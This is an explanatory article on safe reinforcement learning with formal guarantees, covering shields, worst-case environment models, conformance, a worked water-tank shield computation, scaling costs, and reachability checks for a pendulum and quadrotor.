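# Formally verified safe reinforcement learning: shields and worst-case models of the environment

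## Safe reinforcement learning and what a guarantee covers

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and then receives a numerical reward and observes the next state. Over many rounds, it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. Training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, learned partly in this way. Researchers now apply the same methods to robots and cars, where a bad action can injure someone or break something expensive.

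Safe reinforcement learning studies how to train and run reinforcement learning agents without accidents. Most of its methods make accidents rarer. A smaller group comes with a mathematical proof that the agent will not break a stated rule if the environment behaves as the proof assumes.

The standard model of the setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a fixed probability $P(s,a,s')$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent receives a reward $r_t$ at each step $t$ and tries to maximise the expected return $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the start, the agent knows neither the probabilities nor the rewards.

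A reinforcement learning agent has to experiment. A common method is to usually take the action that looks best and otherwise take a random one. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent learning to hover a helicopter, where this method can crash the aircraft repeatedly. They also make the more general point that, without outside knowledge, the agent has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad. Better exploration does not solve this problem, because before the first visit nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes the bad state from a good one. To prevent the first crash, someone has to supply information about the environment in advance.

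### Safety specifications

A proof also needs a precise rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a hot-water tank with a valve on its inflow pipe. One requirement is that the tank never overflows. This is an invariant, a condition that can be checked at a single moment. Another requirement is that an opened valve stays open for at least three seconds, to limit wear. This one can't be checked at a single moment, because whether the valve may close now depends on when it opened. The usual fix is to add a small memory to the state, in this case a count of the seconds since the valve last moved. The rule then becomes a condition on single states of the enlarged model.

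Both rules are safety specifications in the technical sense, meaning that any run that breaks the rule does so after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. "The drone reaches its destination within 30 minutes" is also a safety specification, but "the drone eventually reaches its destination" is not, because at any given moment the drone might still arrive. A method that watches a run step by step may be able to step in before a safety specification is violated, but a violation of an "eventually" rule doesn't happen at any particular step.

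### How strong a guarantee is, and when it holds

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by how strongly they assure safety. Soft constraints address safety only through what the agent optimises. The designer either subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens or sets a constrained problem, such as maximising the expected return while keeping the expected number of accidents below a limit. The agent can still try any action. Probabilistic guarantees limit the chance of a violation using a probabilistic model, which the designer has or estimates from data, but unsafe actions still occasionally get through. Hard guarantees rule out violations as long as their assumptions hold.

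Assurances also differ in when they hold. An assurance may cover training, while the agent is still experimenting; only the policy at convergence, once further training no longer changes it; or the agent in use, where it can meet states that never came up in training. Checking a finished policy can give a hard guarantee in use but none for the training that produced it. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for methods with hard guarantees in both training and operation.

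Penalties are the simplest soft constraint, but even a large penalty may not stop an agent from taking a risk. Suppose the tank is nearly full. Opening the valve now earns 10 points more than waiting, but with probability 1 in 1,000 the outflow stops at the wrong moment, the tank overflows, and the agent loses 1,000 points. The expected penalty is only 1 point, so an agent that maximizes expected reward will open the valve.

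- **Training.** The agent learns about the penalty by overflowing the tank.
- **Convergence.** Opening the valve is worth $10 - 1000/1000 = 9$ points more than waiting, on average. The optimal policy therefore opens it every time and floods the floor about once in a thousand openings. Raising the penalty to 100,000 makes waiting optimal, but if the true probability is 1 in 100,000, the advantage of opening is back at 9 points. To choose a penalty that is certainly large enough, the designer has to know how small the probability can be, and that is already a model of the environment. Real agents also estimate from samples. An agent that has opened the valve 200 times in this state, at the original odds, has an 82% chance of never having seen an overflow, in which case the size of the penalty has had no effect on it.
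- **Use.** The policy may meet water levels and flow rates that were absent from training, and nothing it learned about the penalty needs to carry over to them.

Constrained optimisation has much the same gaps, since a limit on an average leaves room for individual runs that go badly.

Experiments are consistent with this. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive around a block, with a penalty and a restart for every crash into a wall. Its reward rose during training, but it was still crashing at the end. Large penalties can also reduce performance. In a small grid world with walls and bombs, their agent with large penalties fell short of the top score that the ordinary unshielded agent reached. Penalties sometimes work tolerably well at convergence. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in Communications of the ACM, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025)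 trained a simulated delivery drone to avoid a second, hostile drone. The agent with only a penalty eventually learned to avoid it and earned about as much reward as the agent with a hard guarantee, but it had to collide before it learned, and learning took far longer.

### The environment as an opponent

Hard guarantees usually come from ignoring probabilities. Könighofer and colleagues describe a drone flying next to a building in a south-west wind. In the MDP, steering north from a certain cell takes the drone north with probability $p$ and into the building with probability $1-p$. The worst-case model keeps both outcomes but drops their probabilities. After each of the agent's actions, an imagined opponent chooses which of the possible outcomes happens. An action counts as safe only if the agent can avoid violations forever afterward, whatever the opponent chooses.

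The analysis has to look ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, so the states in which it is too late to brake must also be forbidden. Finding all such states amounts to solving a two-player game, for which standard algorithms exist.

The proof treats the environment as an adversary, but one limited to the moves in the model. If the model allows the wind to push the drone by one cell and a gust pushes it by two, the proof no longer applies. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, any play in which the environment does something the model excludes counts as a win for the agent, so the agent can win the game even if the real tank overflows.

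Within those limits, the worst-case view doesn't require anyone to estimate how often an event happens. The guarantee is the same whether the gust comes daily or once a decade. The model can also leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's delivery address. A model that keeps only what matters for safety, but still allows every behaviour the real environment can show, is called a safety abstraction. The drawback of the worst-case view is that an extremely unlikely event counts as much as a common one, which makes the system cautious. If the model gives the opponent enough freedom, no safe action remains and the designer has to relax the rule.

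"Worst case" also has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, which is easy to confuse with this one. *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Heger, 1994) proposed judging a policy by its worst possible outcome instead of its average. García and Fernández reproduce an example of Heger's with two policies. One has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$, but its return can be as low as $44 + 2\gamma$. The other always returns $310 + 2\gamma$. The first policy is better by 1 under the ordinary criterion of expected return, but the second is better under Heger's.

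That preference seems sensible, but it does not guarantee safety. The criterion ranks policies by a number, and the top-ranked policy may still break the rule, either because the rewards do not reflect the rule or because every available policy has some run that breaks it. Heger's learning algorithm also has to experience a bad outcome before it lowers its estimate of the action's value, whereas the verified methods have a list of possible bad outcomes before the agent takes its first step.

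### Conformance

Everything then hangs on whether the model includes everything that the real system can do. This property is conformance. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, define several grades of it. The weakest compares reachable sets, where the reachable set $\mathcal{Y}_k$ contains every output (every measurable quantity, such as a water level) that a system can show at step $k$. A model is reachset-conformant if

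$$\mathcal{Y}_k(\text{real system}) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}_k(\text{model})$$

for every step $k$ and every starting state and sequence of inputs under which the system may operate. If the model cannot reach an overflow, neither can the tank. For carrying over safety properties of this step-by-step kind, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, according to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024).

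Reachset conformance may not be enough for rules about sequences. Suppose that over two steps a model outputs either +1, +1 or −1, −1, while the real system outputs either +1, −1 or −1, +1. Both have the reachable set {−1, +1} at each step, so the model is reachset-conformant. But the rule "the sign never changes" holds for the model and fails for the real system. Trace conformance rules out this mismatch by requiring the model to be able to reproduce every complete output sequence of the real system. Simulation conformance is stricter still, because the model must be able to reproduce the system's internal states and outputs together.

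A finite set of measurements cannot establish any of these with certainty for a physical machine, because the definitions cover every possible run. Lützow and colleagues start from an ordinary model, add uncertainty to its inputs and equations, and compute the smallest amounts of uncertainty that cover all the measured runs. With $n$ measured runs and $d$ adjustable amounts, the probability that the model covers a new run is on average at least $1 - d/(n+1)$. For a pendulum with $d = 5$ and 500 runs, that is about 99%. They can also state, with confidence above 99.9999%, that the coverage is at least 95%. Raising the coverage bound to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

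So when the model comes from data in this way, a hard guarantee about the model becomes a statistical guarantee about the machine. The statistics also assume that new runs come from the same distribution as the measured ones. That assumption is especially doubtful for a learning agent, because its policy keeps changing during training, and so do the inputs it sends to the machine. The machine may change too. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) worked with a test bench for car brakes. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, they recommend enlarging the uncertainty as soon as someone swaps a component, then recalibrating on new measurements.

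Often there is no adequate model. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) observe that existing methods typically assume the safety-relevant dynamics are known, and that this is seldom realistic. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that provably safe reinforcement learning is not applicable without a conformant model.

### Shields

The best-known way to use such a model is a shield, a component separate from the learner that allows only actions judged safe under the model. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. In the classical, worst-case setting, a shield can be as permissive as safety allows. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) explains this as never blocking an action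 of an agent that already satisfies the specification.

A shield computed in advance works from the first step of training, and it works with any learner because the proof does not depend on how the agent picks its actions. But the guarantee covers the agent and the shield together. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy of an agent trained behind a post-shield may still include unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

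The idea of a shield comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) considered circuits too complex to verify in full, such as a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. They attach a small, automatically generated circuit, the shield, to the controller. It corrects the output if both roads would get a green light, or if either would get one while an emergency vehicle approaches. Earlier work on runtime enforcement, which corrects a system while it runs, had halted the program or held back its actions until they proved harmless. A traffic-light controller can do neither, so the shield has to correct each output immediately, without knowing what comes next.

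That shield needed no model of the traffic because it controlled the signals that the rule was about. When Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to learning agents in 2017, the rules were often about things that the agent influences only through its environment, such as a water level or the distance to a wall. Constructing the shield therefore required a model of the environment, and the guarantee depended on the real environment conforming to that model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* credits Nathan Fulton and André Platzer with a related design from 2018, developed independently and built around a theorem prover. It also places shields within supervisory control theory, where engineers have studied high-level controllers that disable some actions of lower-level ones since the 1980s.

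According to the same overview, shields can now handle models with billions of states, though real applications may need far more. After early work on computer games, shields have begun to appear in robotics and autonomous driving. Könighofer and colleagues stress that the guarantees are always relative to the model. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it, and a shield that rules out every state marked "collision" cannot make a vision system recognise the obstacle. The first open challenge they list is how to obtain a reliable model of the world.

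## A water tank: computing a shield from a finite model

The hot-water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inflow valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and whenever the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand. The agent picks a valve setting every second and tries to learn how to run the tank with the least energy. The shield deals only with the water level and the valve, not with energy use.

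### The rule as a formula

Before a program can compute a shield, someone has to write the rule in a language that the program can process. Alshiekh and colleagues use linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The tank needs two of them. $G$ reads "at every moment from now on", and $X$ reads "one second later". The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and $\to$ means "if … then". The whole specification is

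$$
\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level} > 0) \;\wedge\; G(\text{level} < 100)\\
& \wedge\; G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \to (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)\\
& \wedge\; G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \to (XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line means that the level is always above 0 and below 100. The second means that, at every moment, if the valve is open now and closed one second later, it is also closed two and three seconds later, which makes three closed seconds in a row. The third line is the same with "open" and "closed" swapped.

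A standard algorithm turns a safety formula into a specification automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the run second by second. One of these is an error state, which the automaton enters exactly when the run breaks the rule. The tank's automaton has six other states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or three or more. If the automaton is in "open for one second" and reads "close", it moves to the error state.

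The automaton distinguishes only three water levels, "below 1 litre", "1 to 99" and "above 99", and the first and last lead to the error state. This rounding is conservative and makes one litre at each end of the tank unusable.

### The tank as a second automaton

The safety abstraction is also an automaton. It has 100 ordinary states, one for each one-litre band of the water level, and its transitions come from the flow rates. With the valve open, the level rises by between $1 - 1 = 0$ and $2 - 0 = 2$ litres a second. With the valve closed, it falls by between 0 and 1 litre a second. If the automaton reads a change outside these ranges, such as a jump from 50 to 60 litres in one second, it moves to an error state, which means that the model of the tank was wrong. This state is separate from the specification automaton's error state, which means that the rule is broken.

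Running the two automata side by side gives the safety game. A state of the game is a pair of a level band and a valve history, and there are $100 \times 6 = 600$ such pairs. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the pairs in which the rule is broken into one error state and all the pairs in which the model has failed into one "paradise state", so the game has 602 states.

In each round the agent picks a valve setting, and the environment picks any new level that the model allows. (In the formal definition of Alshiekh and colleagues the environment moves first, but in their tank example the agent has to commit before the new level is known, which is the harder case for the agent.)

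### Finding the winning region

The algorithm looks for the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with all states except the error state and keeps deleting. A state goes if, for every action the agent could take there, the environment has some reply that leads out of the current set. In symbols, with $\delta(g,a,\ell)$ for the state that follows $g$ when the agent plays $a$ and the environment replies with level $\ell$,

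$$
W_{k+1} = \{\, g \in W_k : \text{some action } a \text{ has } \delta(g,a,\ell) \in W_k \text{ for every } \ell \,\}.
$$

The set is finite and can only shrink, so it stops changing after finitely many rounds. The remaining states form the winning region $W$. In each state of $W$, the shield allows exactly the actions that lead back into $W$ for every reply.

On the tank this takes two rounds of deletions:

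1. The first round removes states in which the agent has no choice of setting and the level may leave the range within a second. These are the states with more than 97 litres and a valve that has been open for only one or two seconds, and the states with less than 2 litres and a valve that has been closed for only one or two seconds.
2. The second round removes the states from which the agent may be forced into one of those. If the valve has been open for one second and the tank holds 96 litres, the valve must stay open, and a second later the level may be 98 with the valve open for two seconds. That state is already gone, so this one goes too. So do all states with more than 95 litres and a valve open for one second, and all states with less than 3 litres and a valve closed for one second.

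A third round finds nothing to delete. At 3.5 litres with the valve open for a long time, closing has become unsafe, because the level may drop to 2.5 with two closed seconds still to come. But leaving the valve open works, so the state stays and only the action disappears. The result is:

| Valve has been | Winning levels (litres) | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| closed 1 second | 3 to 99 | stay closed |
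| closed 2 seconds | 2 to 99 | stay closed |
| closed 3 seconds or more | 1 to 99 | open up to 93; stay closed from 2 |
| open 1 second | 1 to 95 | stay open |
| open 2 seconds | 1 to 97 | stay open |
| open 3 seconds or more | 1 to 99 | close from 4; stay open up to 97 |

Direct arithmetic gives the same two thresholds, 93 and 4, that Alshiekh and colleagues report. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow. At 2 litres a second with no outflow, that adds 6 litres, and $99 - 6 = 93$. Closing it commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which the level may fall by 3 litres, and $1 + 3 = 4$. After the three seconds, the agent can always switch the valve to stay within the limits, because the level can't rise while the valve is closed and can't fall while it is open. An engineer could calculate these thresholds by hand for a tank, but the algorithm is useful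 because it does the same for rules and models whose interactions nobody could trace by hand.

### Why the shield is correct, and why it blocks no more than it must

The correctness proof is short. While the tank runs, the shield tracks the current game state by feeding both automata the measured levels and the settings that actually reach the valve. The starting state is in the winning region, since otherwise no shield would exist for this rule and this model. From every state in the region, at least one action leads back into the region whatever the environment does, so the shield always has an action to allow. It allows only such actions, so the game never leaves the region. Since the region excludes the error state, the rule can only be broken after the tank does something the model rules out.

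Alshiekh and colleagues also prove minimal interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if every correct shield built on the same abstraction would have to block it. Correctness alone doesn't guarantee this, since a shield could be correct by blocking almost everything. To prove it, suppose the shield has just blocked an action, and consider an imaginary environment that behaves like the abstraction and gives every reply the abstraction permits the same probability. This environment is consistent with the model and with everything observed so far. Since the shield blocked the action, the environment has a way to force a violation after it. The rule is a safety specification, so the violation comes after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of permitted replies has positive probability in the imaginary environment. If the action went through, the rule would therefore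 be broken with positive probability in that environment, whatever the agent did afterwards. Nothing in the shield's inputs distinguishes the imaginary environment from the real one, so a correct shield has to block the action.

The shield is minimal only relative to the abstraction. Suppose the real outflow is always exactly 1 litre a second. Then opening the valve at 95 litres is harmless, because the level rises by at most 1 litre a second and reaches at most 98. The shield still blocks it, because the model allows the outflow to be zero. To let the valve open at 95 litres, someone would have to measure the outflow and put a tighter bound into the model, and the guarantee would then depend on that bound.

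### When the tank departs from the model

The paradise state looks odd at first, because it counts a failure of the model as a victory for the agent. In the formal construction, the safe states of the game are

$$
F^{g} = (F \times Q_{\mathcal M}) \,\cup\, \big(Q \times (Q_{\mathcal M} \setminus F_{\mathcal M})\big),
$$

where $Q$ and $F$ are all states and the safe states of the specification automaton, and $Q_{\mathcal M}$ and $F_{\mathcal M}$ are the same for the abstraction. The first part contains the states in which the rule is intact. The second contains every state in which the abstraction has failed, whether or not the rule is intact.

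The second part confines the environment to moves that the model permits. Without it, the environment could win from any state by making an impossible move, such as filling the tank from 50 litres to 100 in one second, so no state would be winning.

The construction also determines what the shield does after the tank departs from the model. Suppose the valve opens at 93 litres, nobody draws water, and a pressure surge pushes in 3 litres a second. After one second the level is 96 litres, while the model allows at most 95. The game moves to the paradise state, and every action from there leads back to it, so the shield allows every action from then on. An operator would shut the valve at once and accept some wear, but the shield no longer enforces the level limits or the three-second rule, even though the tank has not overflowed yet.

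An engineer can sensibly attach an alarm or an emergency stop to the paradise state, since reaching it proves that the model was wrong. But this safeguard lies outside the guarantee and may trigger too late to help. It also depends on the gauge, as does the proof, which covers only measured levels. If the gauge sticks at 50, the game stays in its winning region while the tank overflows.

### What the agent learns behind the shield

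The same winning region yields both pre-shields and post-shields. Alshiekh and colleagues extend post-shields by letting the agent submit a ranked list of actions instead of a single one. The shield executes the first safe action on the list and chooses one itself only if every listed action is unsafe. This leaves more of the decision to the agent and allows several updates from one step. If the agent lists three actions and all are unsafe, it can update its estimates for all three and for the shield's substitute.

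What the agent should record for a blocked action is a design choice. It can assign the action a penalty, or it can assign it the reward that the substitute earned. With the second option, the agent has no reason to avoid unsafe actions at all, since they work as well as their substitutes. (The pendulum and quadrotor section compares more ways of altering an agent's actions.)

Any learning algorithm that provably converges on MDPs still converges when a shield is added, because the shield can be treated as part of the environment. The result is a new MDP whose states are pairs of an environment state and a shield state. A pre-shield removes the blocked actions from this MDP, while a post-shield gives each blocked action the effects of its substitute. The transition probabilities are fixed in both cases, so the convergence guarantee applies.

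That argument depends on two conditions. First, the agent has to see the shield's state. Suppose it sees only that the tank holds 50 litres, and it chooses "open". If the valve closed one second ago, a post-shield overrides the choice and the level may fall. If the valve closed ten seconds ago, the choice goes through and the level may rise. The same action at the same level can therefore have different effects depending on something the agent can't see, so the process it observes is not Markov. Second, the shield's rule for substituting actions must not change over time. The rule may choose substitutes at random, with a distribution that depends on the environment state, the shield state and the submitted ranking.

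The first condition is unnecessary in a common special case. If the rule is an invariant, such as "never touch a wall", the specification automaton needs no memory. If the latest observation also determines the abstraction's state, the shield needs no memory either, so an agent that sees the environment's state has all the relevant information.

The agent converges to the best policy that the shield allows, which can be worse than the best safe policy for the real tank. In the example with a constant outflow of 1 litre, a policy that opens the valve at 95 litres is safe and might be the best, but the shield blocks it. The convergence argument also applies only to algorithms already proven to converge without a shield. One is tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for state–action pairs and provably finds the best policy under standard conditions. Deep Q-networks replace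 the table with a neural network and have no such general theorem, with or without a shield. The safety proof doesn't depend on convergence, so an agent that never converges is still safe behind the shield.

### Experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested the method on several simulated tasks, using an ordinary desktop computer. The version published in 2018 replaces the Atari game Seaquest with Pac-Man.

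| Task | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid with four bombs | don't hit walls; don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | 2 seconds |
| 15×9 grid with a circling opponent | don't hit walls or the opponent | 0.6 seconds |
| Driving around a block | don't hit walls | 2 seconds |
| Seaquest | surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface with enough oxygen and no divers on board | not reported |
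| Water tank | level limits and the three-second rule | under 1 second |
| Pac-Man in a small maze | don't hit the ghost | under 7 seconds |

In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. Only the unshielded agents collected negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. The shield's details also affected the final policy. In the larger grid, only the agent that submitted rankings of three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the shortest route. The shielded agents that submitted a single action or received penalties were safe but settled on worse routes.

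The driving task shows that a shield can work with a crude abstraction. The car moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The agent, a deep Q-network, receives the car's exact position and heading, while the shield receives only which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall. This can be enough because the car, turning as sharply as it can, needs only about 23 pixels to go from facing a wall to driving parallel to it. The shielded car never crashed, and it learned faster than the unshielded one.

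In Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine and sees only the screen. Shielding left its score unchanged, and the shielded agent never broke the two rules. The shield read depth, oxygen and the number of divers directly from the emulator, so it didn't have to interpret the screen. In the tank task, both shielded and unshielded agents found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones took much less time. The shielded Pac-Man agent cleared the maze from the first episode.

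Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in a grid world where a second character tries to catch the agent. Their shield treats that character as the opponent in a safety game and accepts no risk of capture. The Pac-Man section covers shields that accept a small risk. In results averaged over five runs, the shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept clear of its pursuer. The unshielded agent never learned to evade the pursuer properly and kept getting caught throughout training.

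The agent learns faster in these tasks because the shield already solves the hard part, which the agent would otherwise have to learn through failures. The experiments can't test the assumption behind the guarantee, that the environment conforms to the abstraction. In the two grid worlds, the abstraction was an exact copy of the simulated environment, so conformance held by construction. The same is true of Pranger and Könighofer's environments, where the software generates the model from the definition of the grid, but a real tank has no such definition.

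### How the cost grows

The computation takes only a few seconds, but the tank has only 602 states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same computation in the opposite direction. It starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds states from which the environment can force a visit to the set, stopping when there are no more to add. The time this takes grows only linearly with the size of the game graph.

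The trouble is the size of the graph, because the state counts of combined components multiply. If the agent controls two such tanks and some rule links them, so that they need a joint shield, the game has about $600^2 = 360{,}000$ states. With three tanks it has 216 million. Level bands of a tenth of a litre would multiply the count by ten for each tank. A rule that requires more memory also adds states. The six valve histories would become 120 if each setting had to last a minute.

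Some formulas produce larger automata than these examples do. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) notes that for certain fragments of temporal logic, the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, growing like $2^{2^n}$. One of these fragments is co-safe LTL, whose formulas are the negations of safety formulas, so the same bound applies to shields. For typical robot tasks, the automaton stays small and the model of the environment accounts for most of the computation, especially when several other agents move in it.

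The first remedy is to leave things out of the model. The amount of computation depends on the specification and the abstraction, so features of the real system that don't affect safety add nothing to it. However complicated the energy curve of the tank's heater, the game would still have 602 states. Another remedy is to store sets of states compactly as logical formulas, in data structures called binary decision diagrams, instead of listing the states one by one. Pranger and Könighofer maintain Tempest, which to their knowledge is the only tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments. It now also handles games against an opponent, but it still lists every state explicitly, which they say restricts it to small state spaces. A newcomer using Tempest should therefore not expect to handle models with billions of states, which the 2025 overview mentions.

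The computation required grows much more steeply if the agent can't observe the full state, as Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) explain in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*. The shield then has to cover sets of states the system might be in. A model with 10 states has 1,023 such non-empty sets, and one with 100 states has about $10^{30}$. Carr and colleagues split the environment into parts, for example the four quadrants of a grid, compute a shield for each part and join the shields at the borders. This kept agents safe in environments two orders of magnitude larger than other model-based methods could manage. The method works for problems that divide naturally into parts, but not all problems do.

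### Shields for rules that change

So far, we have assumed that the rule is fixed before the shield is computed. But a robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves, and each one adds a new "don't hit this" to the rule. Recomputing the shield at every step is slow. Computing a shield in advance for every possible rule is infeasible, because 400 possible obstacle locations would give $2^{400}$ combinations.

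*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes an intermediate approach. The program computes one small shield in advance for each possible position of a single obstacle, 400 in this example. When the robot sees several obstacles, the program allows only the actions that all the corresponding shields allow.

That intersection isn't yet a shield, because it can leave the robot with no allowed action. If one obstacle lies ahead to the left and another ahead to the right, there may be a position where the first shield allows only a right turn and the second only a left turn. The program has to delete any such position, then any position from which the environment could force the robot into a deleted one, and so on. This is the same deletion algorithm used for the tank, but it runs on a graph with far fewer edges because the single-obstacle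 shields have already removed most of the unsafe moves.

The method relies on minimal interference. Each single-obstacle shield blocks only what it must to avoid its own obstacle, so the intersection of the shields still allows every policy that is safe for all the obstacles together. Corsi and colleagues prove this for a robot that moves in continuous space. They lay a grid over the space and over-approximate the movement between cells, so "minimal" again means minimal relative to the grid. If the grid is coarse, the program may find no shield even though a safe way to steer exists.

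A shield must also account for obstacles beyond the range of the robot's sensors. If it is correct only for the visible area, it might steer the robot to the edge of that area at full speed, where an obstacle could come into view too late to avoid. Corsi and colleagues therefore treat everything outside the visible area as unsafe. At each step the program tries to compute a new shield for the new view. If the robot's position isn't in the new shield's winning region, the program keeps using the old shield until the robot is in the winning region of a later one. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe and always has an allowed action, provided that the first shield exists and that all obstacles stand still, so the proof doesn't cover a room with people walking through it.

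They tested this in simulation on a wheeled robot with bounded random disturbances. The advance computation took about three minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 on the finest. Updating the shield then took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, and on the finest grid it was up to five times faster than recomputing from scratch. But the robot's model advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so updates that take several seconds are too slow for a moving robot. In some runs the robot also got stuck. It was still safe, because a safety specification doesn't require the robot to reach a destination.

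## A pendulum and a quadrotor: bounded disturbances and the effect on learning

The tank's shield can work through its states one by one because the model rounds the water level to whole litres. For a drone, rounding still leaves too many states. A drone that moves in a vertical plane has six state variables: two coordinates, two speeds, a tilt angle and the rate at which the tilt changes. Dividing each into 100 bands would give $100^6$ states, or a trillion. Shields for such machines therefore usually work with whole regions of the state space. Krasowski and colleagues compared several such shields on two standard control tasks, keeping a pendulum upright and keeping a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, hovering at a fixed point.

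### Equations with a bounded disturbance

The pendulum stands on a pivot, and a motor pushes it with a strength $a$ that the agent chooses. If $\theta$ is the angle from upright, the angular acceleration is

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta + \frac{1}{ml^2}\,a,$$

where $g$ is gravity, $l$ the length and $m$ the mass. The first term is gravity, which pulls harder the further the pendulum leans. The second is the motor. Nothing else acts on the pendulum, so its state and the action determine what happens next.

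For the quadrotor, the agent chooses a thrust $a_1$ and a tilt command $a_2$. With horizontal position $x$, height $z$, tilt $\theta$ and constants $k, d_0, d_1, n_0$, the model is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\ddot x &= k a_1 \sin\theta + w_1,\\
\ddot z &= k a_1 \cos\theta - g + w_2,\\
\ddot\theta &= -d_0\theta - d_1\dot\theta + n_0 a_2 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The disturbances $w_1$ and $w_2$ represent whatever the other terms leave out, such as gusts. The proof assumes only that each lies between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s², about 1% of gravity. They have the same role as the environment in the tank's safety game, so safety has to hold for every sequence of values within those bounds.

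Krasowski and colleagues also replace the quadrotor's equations with a linear approximation around the hovering point. For a real drone, the disturbance set would have to cover the error of that approximation as well as the wind. The third equation, which assumes that the drone tilts exactly as the model predicts, would probably also need a disturbance term.

The safety proof depends on the disturbance being bounded. If gusts followed a normal distribution, a gust of any size would be possible and could push the drone anywhere, so no action would be certain to keep it inside a limited region. A designer can cut the distribution off at, say, five standard deviations, but a normally distributed gust exceeds that about once in 1.7 million draws, which at 50 draws a second is about once in ten hours of flight. The drone may well survive such a gust, but the proof doesn't cover it. Krasowski and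 colleagues say that hard guarantees generally can't be given when disturbances are unbounded. Their survey still includes some methods that assume unbounded disturbances, because the same methods would be provably safe with a bound.

### Checking one action

The counterpart of the tank's winning region is a control invariant set. From every state in this set, some available action leads back into the set, whatever the disturbance does. In symbols, with $f(s,a,w)$ for the next state,

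$$\text{for every } s \in S_\varphi \text{ there is an } a \text{ such that } f(s,a,w) \in S_\varphi \text{ for every } w \in W .$$

Suppose the drone must stay below a ceiling. In the benchmark's model, a level drone can accelerate downwards at up to 1.5 m/s², or 1.4 m/s² against the strongest upward gust. If it rises at 1 m/s, it needs 33 cm to stop in still air and 36 cm against the gust. The state of rising at 1 m/s from 35 cm below the ceiling is therefore outside the invariant set, although the drone hasn't touched anything and would probably stop in time.

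Krasowski and colleagues compute such a set before training. While the agent runs, a safety function $\varphi(s,a)$ then judges each proposed action. It returns 1 if the shield can verify the action as safe and 0 otherwise. The check has two steps:

1. Compute a region that contains every state the drone might reach by the next time step, for every allowed disturbance. This is reachability analysis. The exact region may have an awkward shape, so the program encloses it in a simpler one, here a zonotope. A zonotope consists of a centre $c$ plus any combination of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. In two dimensions it may be a parallelogram or a hexagon.
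2. Test whether the zonotope fits inside the invariant set. If the set has flat faces, so that it consists of the states with $Cs \le q$, and the columns of $G$ are the zonotope's vectors, it fits exactly when

$$Cc + |CG|\mathbf{1} \le q .$$

Each row of this inequality checks one face of the set. The left side is the furthest that any point of the zonotope extends towards that face. If one face limits the rising speed to 1 m/s, and the model predicts 0.97 m/s give or take 0.01 for gusts, the test covers every possible gust by comparing a single sum, 0.97 + 0.01 = 0.98, with 1.

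Because the zonotope is larger than the exact region, the safety function may reject a safe action, but it never accepts an unsafe one. If the drone starts in the invariant set and executes only verified actions, it stays in the set from the first step of training for as long as the shield stays on, by the same step-by-step argument as for the tank.

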